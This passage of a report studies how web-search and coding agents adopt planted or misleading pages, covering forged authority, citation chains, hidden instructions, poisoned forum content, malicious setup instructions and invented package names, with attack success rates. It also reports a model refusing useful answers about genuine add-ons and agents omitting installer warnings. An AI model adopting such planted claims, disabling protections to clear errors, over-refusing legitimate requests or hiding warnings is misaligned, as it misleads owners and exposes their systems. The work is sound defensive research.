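5. The answer attributes each side of the disagreement to its sources, or, if there is none, doesn't overstate the agreement.
6. Where there is a conflict, the answer weighs the authority, date and consistency of the sources.

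The researchers first applied these checks to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, that had already passed a check for correctness. In 85 of them (33.2%), the cited pages traced back to too few independent origins, and another 32 (12.5%) failed to mention a conflict in the retrieved pages. Only a third passed every check. An agent that overlooks contrary evidence can easily be wrong on other questions, even though these answers were right.

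To get enough examples of each failure, Zhao and colleagues built 1,160 test cases by rewriting answers and sometimes adding documents to real search results. They then asked models to identify the first check that each case failed, if any. The best open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was right 86.6% of the time. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on every answer, improved from 38.3% to 83.9% after training on similar cases. More thinking again had mixed results, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52.9% at medium effort to 41.6% at high effort.

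The researchers also used the trained checker to train another model to write better answers from fixed search results. The share of its 512 answers that reached the fifth check rose from 19.1% to 40.2%, mostly because of better citations. Among answers that reached the fourth check, the share that missed a conflict fell only from 39% to 35%. An agent can therefore get better at citing sources without getting much better at noticing contrary evidence.

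Looking for conflicts in a separate step seems to help. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that does this. It detected conflicts with an F1 of 88.7 out of 100, compared with 58.6 for the alternative, and its answers were 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate on three benchmarks. That gain falls to 3 to 4 points after correcting for the judging model's bias toward structured answers. In the same tests, Self-RAG, which filters the retrieved text, did slightly worse than ordinary RAG on one benchmark. The paper suggests that it probably removed too much of the contradictory evidence. A scaffold that drops weak pages to save space could make the same mistake, so it should record any conflicting value before dropping a page.

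Mishra and colleagues trained models to write a verdict on each document before answering, and these models also cited better evidence. With a 40-word prompt, they backed 86% to 88% of their claims with a suitable cited document, while untrained models backed at most 11%. Models trained only on the final answers did worse on every measure. The written verdicts also help the owner, since code can check them one page at a time.

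### When to use a formula and when to use a model

A fixed formula works better than a model when the same sources cover many rows, code can compare their values, and the owner has checked enough rows to know how accurate each source is. The formula gives the same result every time, and the owner can see which source determined the result. A model works better when the decision depends on what the text means, such as whether two names refer to one person or whether a page describes 2022 or the present. For example, a formula can't use the word "until" to tell that a sentence describes Halden's old head office.

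Most conflicts that need a web search involve both interpreting language and calculating probabilities. As with the stopping rule, the model can record the information from each page, and code can do the rest, including the calculation. That way, the number of copies doesn't influence the model, and the formula isn't used to interpret language. If the model misreads a date, though, the formula will produce precise probabilities from the wrong value, so the owner should test the reading step separately.

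Websites that appear only once have no track record, so the owner can group them by type, such as registers, newspapers, directories and blogs, and estimate one accuracy per type and column from past conflicts with known answers. Twenty known answers may be enough to choose between agents, but they give only a rough estimate of a source's accuracy. With 95 correct out of 100, the plausible range narrows to about 89% to 98%. The threshold for accepting a value should depend on how much harm an error would do, and 95% is a reasonable starting point for an address that someone can easily correct.

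For Halden, once code has removed the pages that don't cover 2022, the register and the newspaper support Leeds, and one blog wrongly claims the firm was already in York. If newspapers have an accuracy of 0.8 for head offices, the odds for Leeds are $19 \times 4 / 1.5$, or about 51 to 1. This is a probability of 98%, so the pipeline can accept Leeds. But if the reporter took the address from the register, the newspaper adds no evidence. The probability then drops to 93%, just below the threshold, and the case goes to a person.

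## Misleading pages and how often agents adopt their claims

The blog that wrongly put Halden in York in 2022 made an honest mistake, and the formula allowed for such mistakes by giving blogs a low accuracy. Someone who wants the table to list York can do more damage by publishing several pages, making one look like an official source and making the others repeat its claim. The formula will count them all as independent evidence unless an earlier check removes them.

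Researchers measure this danger by adding a planted page, a false or misleading page of their own, to an agent's search results. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent adopts the page's claim or follows its instructions. Every test case contains a planted page, so the rate alone doesn't show how often a real search goes wrong. For that, an owner also needs to know how often such pages turn up:

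$$P(\text{misled}) = P(\text{misleading page in results}) \times P(\text{agent adopts it} \mid \text{page in results})$$

The experiments estimate how often agents adopt a misleading page's claims once the page appears in search results. There is much less evidence on how often such pages appear, which depends on the topic and on whether anyone stands to gain from them.

### One planted page among real results

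*SAFESEARCH*, by Dong and colleagues (not the Dong behind the 2009 truth discovery method), has 300 test cases. Each consists of an ordinary question, a bad outcome to watch for, guidelines for writing the planted page and a checklist for judging the answer. There are 60 cases each for advertising, bias, harmful advice, misinformation and hidden instructions. One question is which antivirus software protects best against ransomware, and the agent fails if it recommends the product that the planted page promotes.

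The search tool returned five real Google results followed by the planted page. That page appeared only in the agent's first search, so an agent that doubted it could search again and get only real pages. The researchers tested 17 models and three kinds of scaffold. The simplest scaffold searches for the user's exact question and gives the model the results. A more flexible one lets the model write up to three queries of its own. The deep research scaffold splits the question into parts, searches for each, and then checks whether it has found enough.

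The table shows the attack success rates for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

| Scaffold | Misinformation | Hidden instructions | All five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed search | 96.7% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Model writes its own queries | 90.6% | 79.4% | 77.8% |
| Deep research | 77.2% | 9.4% | 57.4% |

The deep research scaffold filtered out almost all of the hidden instructions but let most of the false claims through, probably because one model call summarizes the search results before another writes the answer. The summary tends to leave out instructions but keep false claims, which look like any other finding.

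The choice of model mattered even more than the scaffold. Across all 17 models, the average rate was 63.1% with one fixed search and 49.3% when the model wrote its own queries. The lowest rate was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing its own queries. In the same scaffold, GPT-5 never followed a hidden instruction but adopted some of the other planted claims.

These rates are probably too high for a randomly chosen bad page. Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was misled by the planted page and gave a safe answer without it. Only 6.8% of the draft cases with hidden instructions and 31.3% of the advertising cases passed this filter. On the other hand, these rates are for pages that weren't required to be persuasive, and the rate rose when the researchers asked for persuasive ones.

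Many of the misinformation questions were about things with little real coverage, such as a supposed new migraine drug called Neurozap, so the real results contain nothing to contradict the planted page. Halden is in a similar position, since a small firm may have few pages about it.

Users would have trouble noticing the problem. In the scaffold where models wrote their own queries, a model that rated how helpful the answers seemed gave them an average of 92.2 out of 100 with the planted page and 91.4 without it. Complaints about strange answers may therefore be slow to alert an agent's owner.

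### Forged authority and manufactured agreement

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a test called SearchGEO to find out which kinds of false evidence work best. *SAFESEARCH* doesn't show this because it mixes many kinds of bad page. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems will use them.

The test has 44 requests for advice, divided equally among health, finance, law and consumer technology. In each, the planted pages promote an invented brand, such as a supplement for people with diabetes. Thirteen models each answered every request once with clean results and six more times with a different kind of manipulation each time, for a total of 264 attacks per model. No model recommended an invented brand in the 572 clean runs, so every such recommendation during the attacks was due to the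 planted pages.

| What the planted pages did | Average attack success rate | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Hid an instruction to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% (Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Made the claim only in the search snippet | 1.2% | 4.5% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Hid false evidence where a reader wouldn't see it | 2.4% | 18.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Imitated one authoritative source | 14.2% | 27.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
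| Had three seemingly unrelated sources agree | 24.8% | 72.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Linked three sources in a chain of citations | 37.2% | 75.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

Models have evidently become good at ignoring instructions in web pages but not at doubting evidence. For example, Gemini 3 Flash followed instructions hidden in pages 2.3% of the time, but it adopted made-up research findings hidden in the same places 18.2% of the time. A scaffold that only scans pages for suspicious commands would miss most of the attacks that succeeded in this test.

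Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted none of the 264 planted claims, GPT-5.4-mini adopted two (0.8%) and Gemini 3 Flash adopted 83 (31.4%). The average across the 13 models was 13.4%. Cheaper models from the same company often did worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 12.5% and GPT-5.4-nano at 6.4%. A pipeline owner who switches to a cheaper model to save on searches may let in more false values without noticing any other change.

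The chain of citations worked in 65.7% of the consumer technology cases but only 18.2% of the finance cases. It's unclear why, though people may have written more warnings about invented investments than about invented VPN services.

The models with low adoption rates seem to have achieved them in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged pages that looked coordinated and based its answers on the others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.36 searches per request, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that it relied on its training. Doing so works for antivirus software but not for an obscure firm like Halden. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched the most, averaging 4.9 searches per request, and still adopted 9.1% of the claims.

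Gemini 3 Flash was misled 39% of the time with one planted source, 55% with two seemingly unrelated sources that agreed and 77% with three. Extra copies of the same source made almost no difference, whereas the older models that Schuster and colleagues tested came to prefer a claim when they saw the same table twice.

The stopping rule accepts a value once two independent origins support it. It can catch the most successful attack, the citation chain, because following the citations leads back to a single origin. Manufactured agreement is harder to catch because the pages don't cite one another, so two of them appear to satisfy the rule. Here, checking the publisher helps more than tracing links. Chen and colleagues assumed that an attacker couldn't publish on government or university sites or on Wikipedia, so a list of known publishers that left out forums and open blogging sites would have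 excluded the planted pages.

Having the model check its own answer is a weaker safeguard. For a subset of the product cases, the researchers asked each model and GPT-5.4-mini to rate the credibility of the model's answer, without telling either one about the attack. When the attack had worked, the models rated their own answers 0.61 out of 1 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them 0.30. When it had failed, the averages were 0.80 and 0.75. An owner who wants a second opinion would do better to get it from a different model.

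In 15% of the failed attacks with a chain of citations, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim, although it did not recommend the brand. This matters little for a cell that holds only a city name, but it could bias a column of written summaries.

One weakness of SearchGEO is that GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, judged the answers and was also one of the models tested. The researchers partly addressed this by having Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the pages and judge a sample of the answers. At most one result changed with the rewritten pages, and the two models agreed on every answer they both judged. Another weakness is that about 30% of the real search results contained only a snippet, which gave the models less genuine text to compare with the planted pages.

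The highest rate in *SAFESEARCH* was about three times the highest in SearchGEO, but that doesn't show that models improved by that much in nine months. *SAFESEARCH* selected cases that had already fooled a small model and counted several kinds of harm, while SearchGEO counted only recommendations of a brand that didn't exist. The rankings of models within each study are more useful to an owner than comparing rates between the two.

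### Where the page appears in the results

*The Synthetic Web*, by Shah and Ozgur, tested a false article only in first place. Dong and colleagues put their planted page last, and agents still adopted its claims at very high rates. Both teams that compared positions found that position made little difference.

| Test | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFESEARCH*, one page, GPT-4.1-mini | 94.6% | 90.1% | 90.5% |
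| SearchGEO, three agreeing pages, Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% | 63.6% | 76.7% |
| SearchGEO, chain of citations, Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 64.3% | 65.1% |

The rate was highest for first place each time, but only a few points higher than for last place. The larger dip, to 63.6%, could easily be chance because there were only about 44 requests per position.

The results are consistent with how these agents read. In both studies, the search tool gave the model the text of the results along with their titles, so the model read even the page in last place, which a person scanning a list of links might never reach. Agents in the Synthetic Web had to use titles and snippets to choose which articles to open, so position might matter more there, but nobody has tested this. Both comparisons also used models that were easy to mislead, and a more resistant model might pay more attention to rank.

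An attacker's page may therefore succeed from any place in the results. An owner can reduce the chance of picking up a bad page by taking fewer results. But Dong and colleagues found that when the planted page was among the results, agents adopted its claim more often if they saw fewer real pages beside it.

### More searches, warnings and filters

Some changes to the scaffold do help. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a budget of three, six or nine searches. In one version the model could stop at any point, and in the other the scaffold made it use the whole budget.

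| Scaffold | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes its own queries, may stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Model writes its own queries, must use the budget | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, may stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use the budget | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

A larger search budget did not lower the attack success rate for the agent that could stop early, because it seldom used the extra searches. Forcing it to use all nine searches halved the rate. Deep research had looked safer than the simpler scaffold mainly because it used more of its budget. When both had to make the same number of searches, the simpler scaffold was safer.

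Extra searches may help less on the live web, because in these tests they returned only real pages. When the researchers made the agent search three times and planted the page in the last set of results instead, the agent adopted its claim more often. Someone who wants to mislead an agent about Halden can also write pages that match the obvious follow-up queries. Extra searches help most when they go to a different kind of source where an outsider can't publish, such as the company register.

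Warnings in the prompt are the easiest defence to add, but Dong and colleagues found that a reminder about unreliable websites barely helped. Having GPT-4.1-mini inspect each result before the agent saw it worked better, cutting the attack success rate by roughly half. This filter caught 44.2% of the planted pages, mostly because they were poorly disguised. Better disguised pages would presumably get past it more often. When the same model had to write an answer, it adopted 90.5% of the planted claims, so it often didn't use its ability to recognise bad pages while answering a question.

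Chen and colleagues also tried a much longer warning, based on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The warning ranked types of evidence in five levels, called for two or three independent sources and described the signs of hidden instructions. They also ran the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with nearly default settings.

| Model | No defence | Long warning | OpenClaw |
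|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The long warning helped all three models, which the short reminder did not, but it was far from a complete defence. It didn't help Gemini 3 Flash against the chain of citations, where the rate was 65.9% before the warning and 68.2% after.

With OpenClaw, the success rate of forged authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1% against Gemini 3 Flash but fell against the other two models. Chen and colleagues didn't find out which part of OpenClaw caused these changes. An owner therefore can't assume that a model's published attack success rate will hold inside a different scaffold.

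### Recommending software that doesn't exist

GPT-5.4-mini looked very safe in the main SearchGEO test but less safe in a smaller test of software recommendations. Users of the OpenClaw assistant can install skills, which are add-ons that let it do new things. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend skills for ten high-stakes jobs, such as running a payroll. For each job, they also ran a version in which three planted sources promoted a skill the researchers had made up.

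With clean results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time. With the planted sources, it in all ten cases recommended the invented skill and supplied the command to install it. The problem also occurred outside OpenClaw. In 18 cases across three families of add-ons, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 invented skills and GPT-5.5, a stronger model, accepted 16.

This fits the idea that GPT-5.4-mini relied on its memory in the main test. Add-ons for a new assistant are probably too recent to be in its training data, so it had to rely on the pages. Most facts that a pipeline looks up are probably more like the add-ons, because there would be less reason to search if the model could reliably answer from memory.

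Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, accepted none of the invented skills, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten clean cases. In eight of them it treated OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe, although they were real. When the researchers changed four of the jobs so that the skill would only read information, it stopped treating them as fake or unsafe but still gave no useful answer in three. In a few clean tests with another assistant and with ordinary developer tools, it didn't reject anything genuine.

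A model with an attack success rate of zero may therefore be rejecting good evidence along with bad. In a pipeline, an unnecessary refusal usually does less harm than a false value, since the conflict stays open. But if a model refused every case involving an unfamiliar name, the owner would pay for searches that settle nothing. The owner should count false refusals as well as false acceptances, using real cases with known answers.

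### Misleading pages on the live web

Nobody has a good estimate of how often real searches return misleading pages. Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of top-ten results were content farms, or about 0.4 per query, so an agent that reads ten results will encounter one fairly often. But a content farm can still get a fact right, such as a city, so this figure overstates the risk for any particular fact.

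Dong and colleagues also measured the effect of ordinary search results, with no planted page. They asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 everyday yes-or-no questions about health, with and without a Google search. The search changed its answer in 46 cases. Most of these changes made the model more accepting of risky or unproven treatments, often after it read personal blogs. A larger model might have changed fewer answers.

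Consider a hypothetical pipeline that runs 10,000 searches a night, one in 200 of which returns a misleading page about the fact in question. By the formula, about seven wrong values would enter the table each night at SearchGEO's average rate of 13.4%, and about 39 would at the 77.8% that GPT-4.1-mini reached when it wrote its own queries. If someone has deliberately targeted a question, the chance of meeting a misleading page is much higher than one in 200, and avoiding wrong values depends almost entirely on the choice of model and the checks on sources.

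Some web pages contain hidden instructions, but they are rare. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for about 4,000 known phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 hidden instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Other data sources brought the total to about 15,300. The true number is probably higher, because their method misses any instruction with unfamiliar wording.

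In the main dataset, site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites. Many were meant to protect content from AI systems or expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 in the full collection were meant to manipulate someone's reputation. On a single site, 540 pages had instructions for models to treat the page as the authority on its topic and distrust every other source, which is a direct threat to a pipeline that resolves conflicts.

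Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models followed the instructions in a page up to 8% of the time when they received it as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, so a scaffold can remove many of them by passing on only the visible text. This filtering would also have removed the hidden false evidence in SearchGEO, but not the visible forgeries, which worked far better.

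Public forums and wikis are easier to exploit, because anyone can add to a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that agents kept returning to the same user-written pages for common topics. Antipov (2026) reports in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*, a Russian news article on the study, that such pages made up nearly a quarter of all the links the agents cited.

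The Cornell researchers altered the text of real pages on its way to the agent, without posting anything online. When they changed one page, in some cases by as few as 13 words, agents retrieved the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. The agents didn't necessarily accept the claims they cited, but the altered text did reach the final answer. Removing all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse. A pipeline that only needs addresses and dates would lose much less by excluding those pages, because registers and company sites cover the same facts.

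Such content can affect a live product. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance, and that Vance had died too. Dellinger (2026) reports in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* that users of a Reddit forum had been spreading the story of Vance's death to feed false information to AI models. Dellinger attributes the rest to the AI making false connections between sources. If so, the answer contained an error that the forum users hadn't planned, and an attack success rate wouldn't count that kind of harm.

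DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on other companies' models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano. A false claim that a president has died is about as easy to check as any claim, because thousands of current news pages contradict it.

Tests of consumer chatbots are more encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They took 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed it had. In mid-July 2026 they put the questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

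The chatbots rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search engines failed to challenge it more often than the chatbots did. NPR counted a search engine as failing when every relevant result on the first page repeated the story uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the plain links. Google's summaries still rejected most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed more often than not. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still contained useful context.

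This result is better than the one NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported the year before. In that test, ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same year, the share of questions the tools declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained live search. The two tests used different questions and tools, so they don't prove that chatbots have improved since.

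Results also vary for the same question. When NPR asked ChatGPT how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition for the president's resignation, it warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate NewsGuard test, DeepSeek was asked in Mandarin and cited Russian state media for the false claim that over a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site from a network of fake news outlets reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. The owner of a pipeline that searches in several languages would need to test each language.

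Accurate pages were also more likely to exist for the claims in the NPR test than for those a pipeline often has to check, because the false stories had spread widely enough for NewsGuard to investigate them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give false information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This describes the web's coverage of many small companies fairly well, and fact-checkers don't cover details such as where Halden had its head office.

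A pipeline would also lose the caveats that made some of the chatbots' answers better. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI repeated the false story and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It added in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. A patient reader might see that warning, but a program that extracts one value from the answer would take the false claim without it.

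## When the answer becomes a command or a setting

If the pipeline's owner finds York in Halden's row next week, they can change it back to Leeds. A command is harder to undo. When an agent searches for the cause of an error and runs the fix it finds, the fix takes effect at once and with the agent's permissions. An agent that sets up servers can usually install programs, change settings and read the passwords and access keys on the machine, and any program it starts can often do the same.

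It is also harder to tell whether the answer was good. A setting can work as a web page described and still be a bad choice. Many error messages come from a protection that is working as intended, and the quickest way to stop them is often to turn the protection off. Users soon complain about a server timeout that is too short, but a server that has lost a protection may run smoothly until someone exploits the gap.

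### Two fixes for a certificate error

Suppose the pipeline that builds the Halden table moves to a new server, and a deployment agent, which installs and configures software, must get it running. Every night the pipeline downloads its three databases from the company's internal file store. When the server connects, the file store sends a certificate, a signed file that links the store's name to an encryption key. The server accepts the certificate only if the signature traces back to an authority on its list of trusted authorities. The company signs its own certificates, and nobody has added its authority to the new server's list, so the download stops with a certificate error.

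The agent searches for the error message. Some pages recommend installing the missing certificate, and others recommend a setting that turns off certificate checking. Both fixes remove the error, so the methods for weighing sources don't help, and either fix could easily meet the stopping rule's requirement of two independent origins. Since "What removes this error?" has at least two true answers, the agent should instead ask how the server can accept the company's file store and still refuse everyone else. Only installing the certificate does that.

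When checking is off, the server still encrypts the connection but no longer confirms who is at the other end. Someone who can intercept traffic on the network could pose as the file store, collect the pipeline's password and send back altered databases. The pipeline would then use forged records to decide between Leeds and York.

| Test | Before any change | Certificate installed | Checking switched off |
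|---|---|---|---|
| Download from the real file store | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Download from a test server with an untrusted certificate | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

An agent working only to clear the error will run the first test, which gives the same result for both fixes. The second test needs a server that the owner has deliberately given a bad certificate. Adding an expired certificate and one with the wrong name also helps, because some settings disable only part of the check. The owner should write these tests before the agent starts work.

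Installing a certificate can also go wrong. A common shortcut is to download it from the server that caused the error and trust it without checking. If an impostor answered, the agent would add the impostor's certificate to the trusted list, and both tests could still pass. The certificate has to reach the agent by another route, from someone in the company who knows it is genuine. Like Halden's credit limit, it is private information that a web search can't supply.

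Published instructions for agents contain shortcuts like this. ClawHub's *Perry Coding Agents*, a listing for an agent add-on, includes a command that connects to a remote machine without checking the machine's identity. The security review on the same page advises against doing this by default and recommends storing the machine's known key instead. An agent that copied only the command would connect successfully, but without the identity check.

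Studies of AI-written code have found a similar gap between working and being safe. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in which Ilya Kabanov gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 200 coding tasks, each designed to test for a particular security flaw. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw. Checkmarx, which sells software security, paid for the study but said it had no influence on the tests or conclusions. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, another security company, lists a best score of 84.9% for working code and 24% for secure code. Writing a program differs from changing a setting, so these rates don't carry over to the certificate error, but they suggest that an owner can't treat a passed functional test as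 evidence of safety.

### How often coding searches return malicious pages

The pages about the certificate were written in good faith, but some pages that agents find while coding are malicious. In the WebSec Benchmark of November 2026, AIR Research Lab tried to measure how often this happens. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lab sent 4,719 ordinary coding queries, such as how to fix errors, install packages and choose libraries, to eight search services that agents use, including Brave, Tavily and Perplexity. The lab checked more than 282,000 results.

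In 534 searches, the results included content already known to be malicious. The rate ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%, depending on the service. If every query went to all eight services, there were 37,752 searches and the overall rate was 1.4%. At that rate, an agent that ran 50 independent searches would have about an even chance of seeing at least one malicious result. The lab also counted 1,026 exposures to the broader category of malicious or risky content.

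AIR Research Lab belongs to AIR Security, which sells a firewall for AI agents and so benefits if customers think search results are dangerous. The company had just raised $50 million, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026). The lab's figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check what it counted as malicious because it hasn't published its queries or its scanner.

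The rate also depends on the choice of queries. The lab started with 8,684 recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed real software problems, picked the 850 with the most searching, and wrote 50 plausible queries for each. That would give 42,500 queries, and Faisal doesn't explain how the lab narrowed them down to 4,719. The rate could be higher or lower for an agent that only configures database servers.

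As with false claims, exposure leads to harm only if the agent acts on the page, and here the action also has to do damage. WebSec measured only the exposure. The agent may use the first result when the malicious page is in seventh place, or it may open the malicious page and reject it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent acts on one exposure in fifty and that half of those actions do damage. At the 1.4% rate, 10,000 searches would lead to one or two damaging commands. That is few compared with the wrong values in a table, but one such command could leak every password that the agent can read.

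All three steps happened in the case Dong and colleagues describe, where a developer lost about $2,500 by using code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page. Testing whether the program ran would not have caught the problem, because a program can do its job and still send someone else a copy of a private key, the secret that controls an account. An unattended pipeline also wouldn't have a person between the search and the command, as this case did.

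WebSec also found a type of attack that AIR calls a "web hole", in which someone registers an abandoned web address that still ranks well and fills it with malicious content. The address may still be on the owner's list of known publishers, so the owner needs to review that list from time to time. Sites can also send different content to agents and people, which the lab checked for by fetching every page twice, once as an agent and once as a browser. A reviewer who opens the link in a browser may therefore see a harmless page, which is another reason to keep a copy of what the agent received.

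### The setup-instruction study

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave coding agents small Python projects to set up, to learn what agents do once they have bad instructions. Setting up a project usually means installing packages, which are ready-made code the project relies on. A package can run its own code during installation, with the permissions of whoever installs it, so a warning after an agent has installed the wrong one may come too late.

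The researchers changed only the projects' setup instructions and related files. Each of twelve scenarios contained a different problem, such as a misspelled package name, an untrusted server to download from, or a version with a known security flaw. They tested nine pairings of four commercial scaffolds and seven models. They always asked the agent to read the files, install everything and check that the project worked, and never mentioned security. They counted a problem as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing.

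The table adds up the results of all nine combinations for some of the scenarios.

| Problem in the instructions | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 |
| Plausible variant of a name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| Untrusted package server on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| Untrusted package server at a public web address | 30 of 90 |
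| Untrusted server hidden in the list of packages | 25 of 90 |
| Version with a known security flaw | 0 of 270 |
| Error message that suggests installing an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

Agents were far better at catching bad names than bad sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this comes from training data. Security warnings often list misspelled names, whereas companies routinely add their own package servers, so an extra server looks normal. Kong and colleagues likewise found that the models they tested often accepted disguised malicious web addresses. Results varied widely between setups. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold caught everything except the flawed versions, while the Cursor scaffold missed the bad sources in the table in every run.

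The scaffold also made a large difference when the model stayed the same. On the same project, Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted server running on the same machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern with the untrusted server at a public address, catching it in none of ten runs in Claude Code and all ten in Copilot CLI.

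Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to a pause in Claude Code before a command runs, and the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's prompt. Both explanations are plausible, but the scaffolds also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't vary these differences one at a time. The comparison does show that an owner has to test the scaffold and model together. Chen and colleagues' results with OpenClaw led to the same conclusion for false claims.

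The agents could often identify problems afterwards that they had missed during installation. Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs of one test, then identified it in all ten when the user casually asked for a security review. Opus 4.8 installed every version with a known flaw but named the flaw afterwards in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. A warning after installation may still be useful for a flawed version, because the flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, but a malicious package's code has already run by then.

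Prompts helped only with the danger they mentioned, so an owner who relies on them has to think of every danger in advance. When OpenAI's Codex agents got increasingly specific instructions to examine package sources, their detection of the hidden server rose from zero to 93%, but they still installed a flawed version every time. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to check versions raised its result on that problem from 2 out of 10 to 10 out of 10.

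Agents may also fail to pass on a warning from another program. npm, the installer for JavaScript packages, automatically reports known flaws after installation. In 20 such cases, Opus 4.8 passed on the warning every time and GPT-5.5 did so once. The pipeline's code should therefore read the installer's output directly instead of relying on the agent's summary.

As a remedy, the researchers wrote a program of about 400 lines that stops each install command and checks the package's name, age, source and version before anything runs. It caught the problem in ten of the eleven scenarios it targeted. It missed the one in which an error message suggested a package, because that package was real and had nothing visibly wrong with it, but every agent had caught that one. The program also wrongly flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. These results probably overstate how well it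 works, since Bagmar and Saraf tested it on problems they had built it to catch. It also can't check installs whose command doesn't name a package. It is still a much firmer safeguard than a prompt, because it doesn't depend on the agent remembering to be careful.

The study has no human comparison, so it can't show that agents are worse than developers at this. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since then. More importantly for a pipeline that searches the web, the bad instructions were in the project's own files. The agents trusted those files but distrusted a suggestion in an error message, and it's unclear whether they would treat a web page more like the files or the error message. In SearchGEO's software test, GPT-5.4-mini supplied install commands for invented add-ons, which suggests that some models treat search results much like the project's files.

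In a demonstration with no real victim, 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, combined a setup error with a harmful fix. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), the project looked clean, but when Claude Code tried to fix the error, it ran a documented step that gave an attacker the developer's access. As in the certificate case, the agent was trying to make an error go away, and the instructions included a quick way to do it.

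### Invented package names

Language models sometimes make up plausible package names, and an attacker can register one and wait for agents to install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

An article on longform.social describes how a model made up an npm package called react-codeshift. The name had spread to 237 GitHub repositories by the time Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, registered it, and an attacker could have registered it first.

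An agent that checks names by searching could find an invented package name in dozens of repositories and conclude that the package is genuine, although all the mentions come from one model's mistake. Checking that the package exists works only until someone registers it. Comparing dates is a better check. If instructions recommended a package before anyone had registered it, the people who wrote them can't have got it from the public registry. The agent should also follow the link to the package from the software's official site.

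Invented names seem to be less of a problem for well-known software. Bagmar and Saraf gave their agents a project that used Celery, a popular Python package, without naming the package in the instructions. All seven models found the right name in every run. A pipeline is more likely to get an invented name for a small or new tool, because the model's training data contains less about it.

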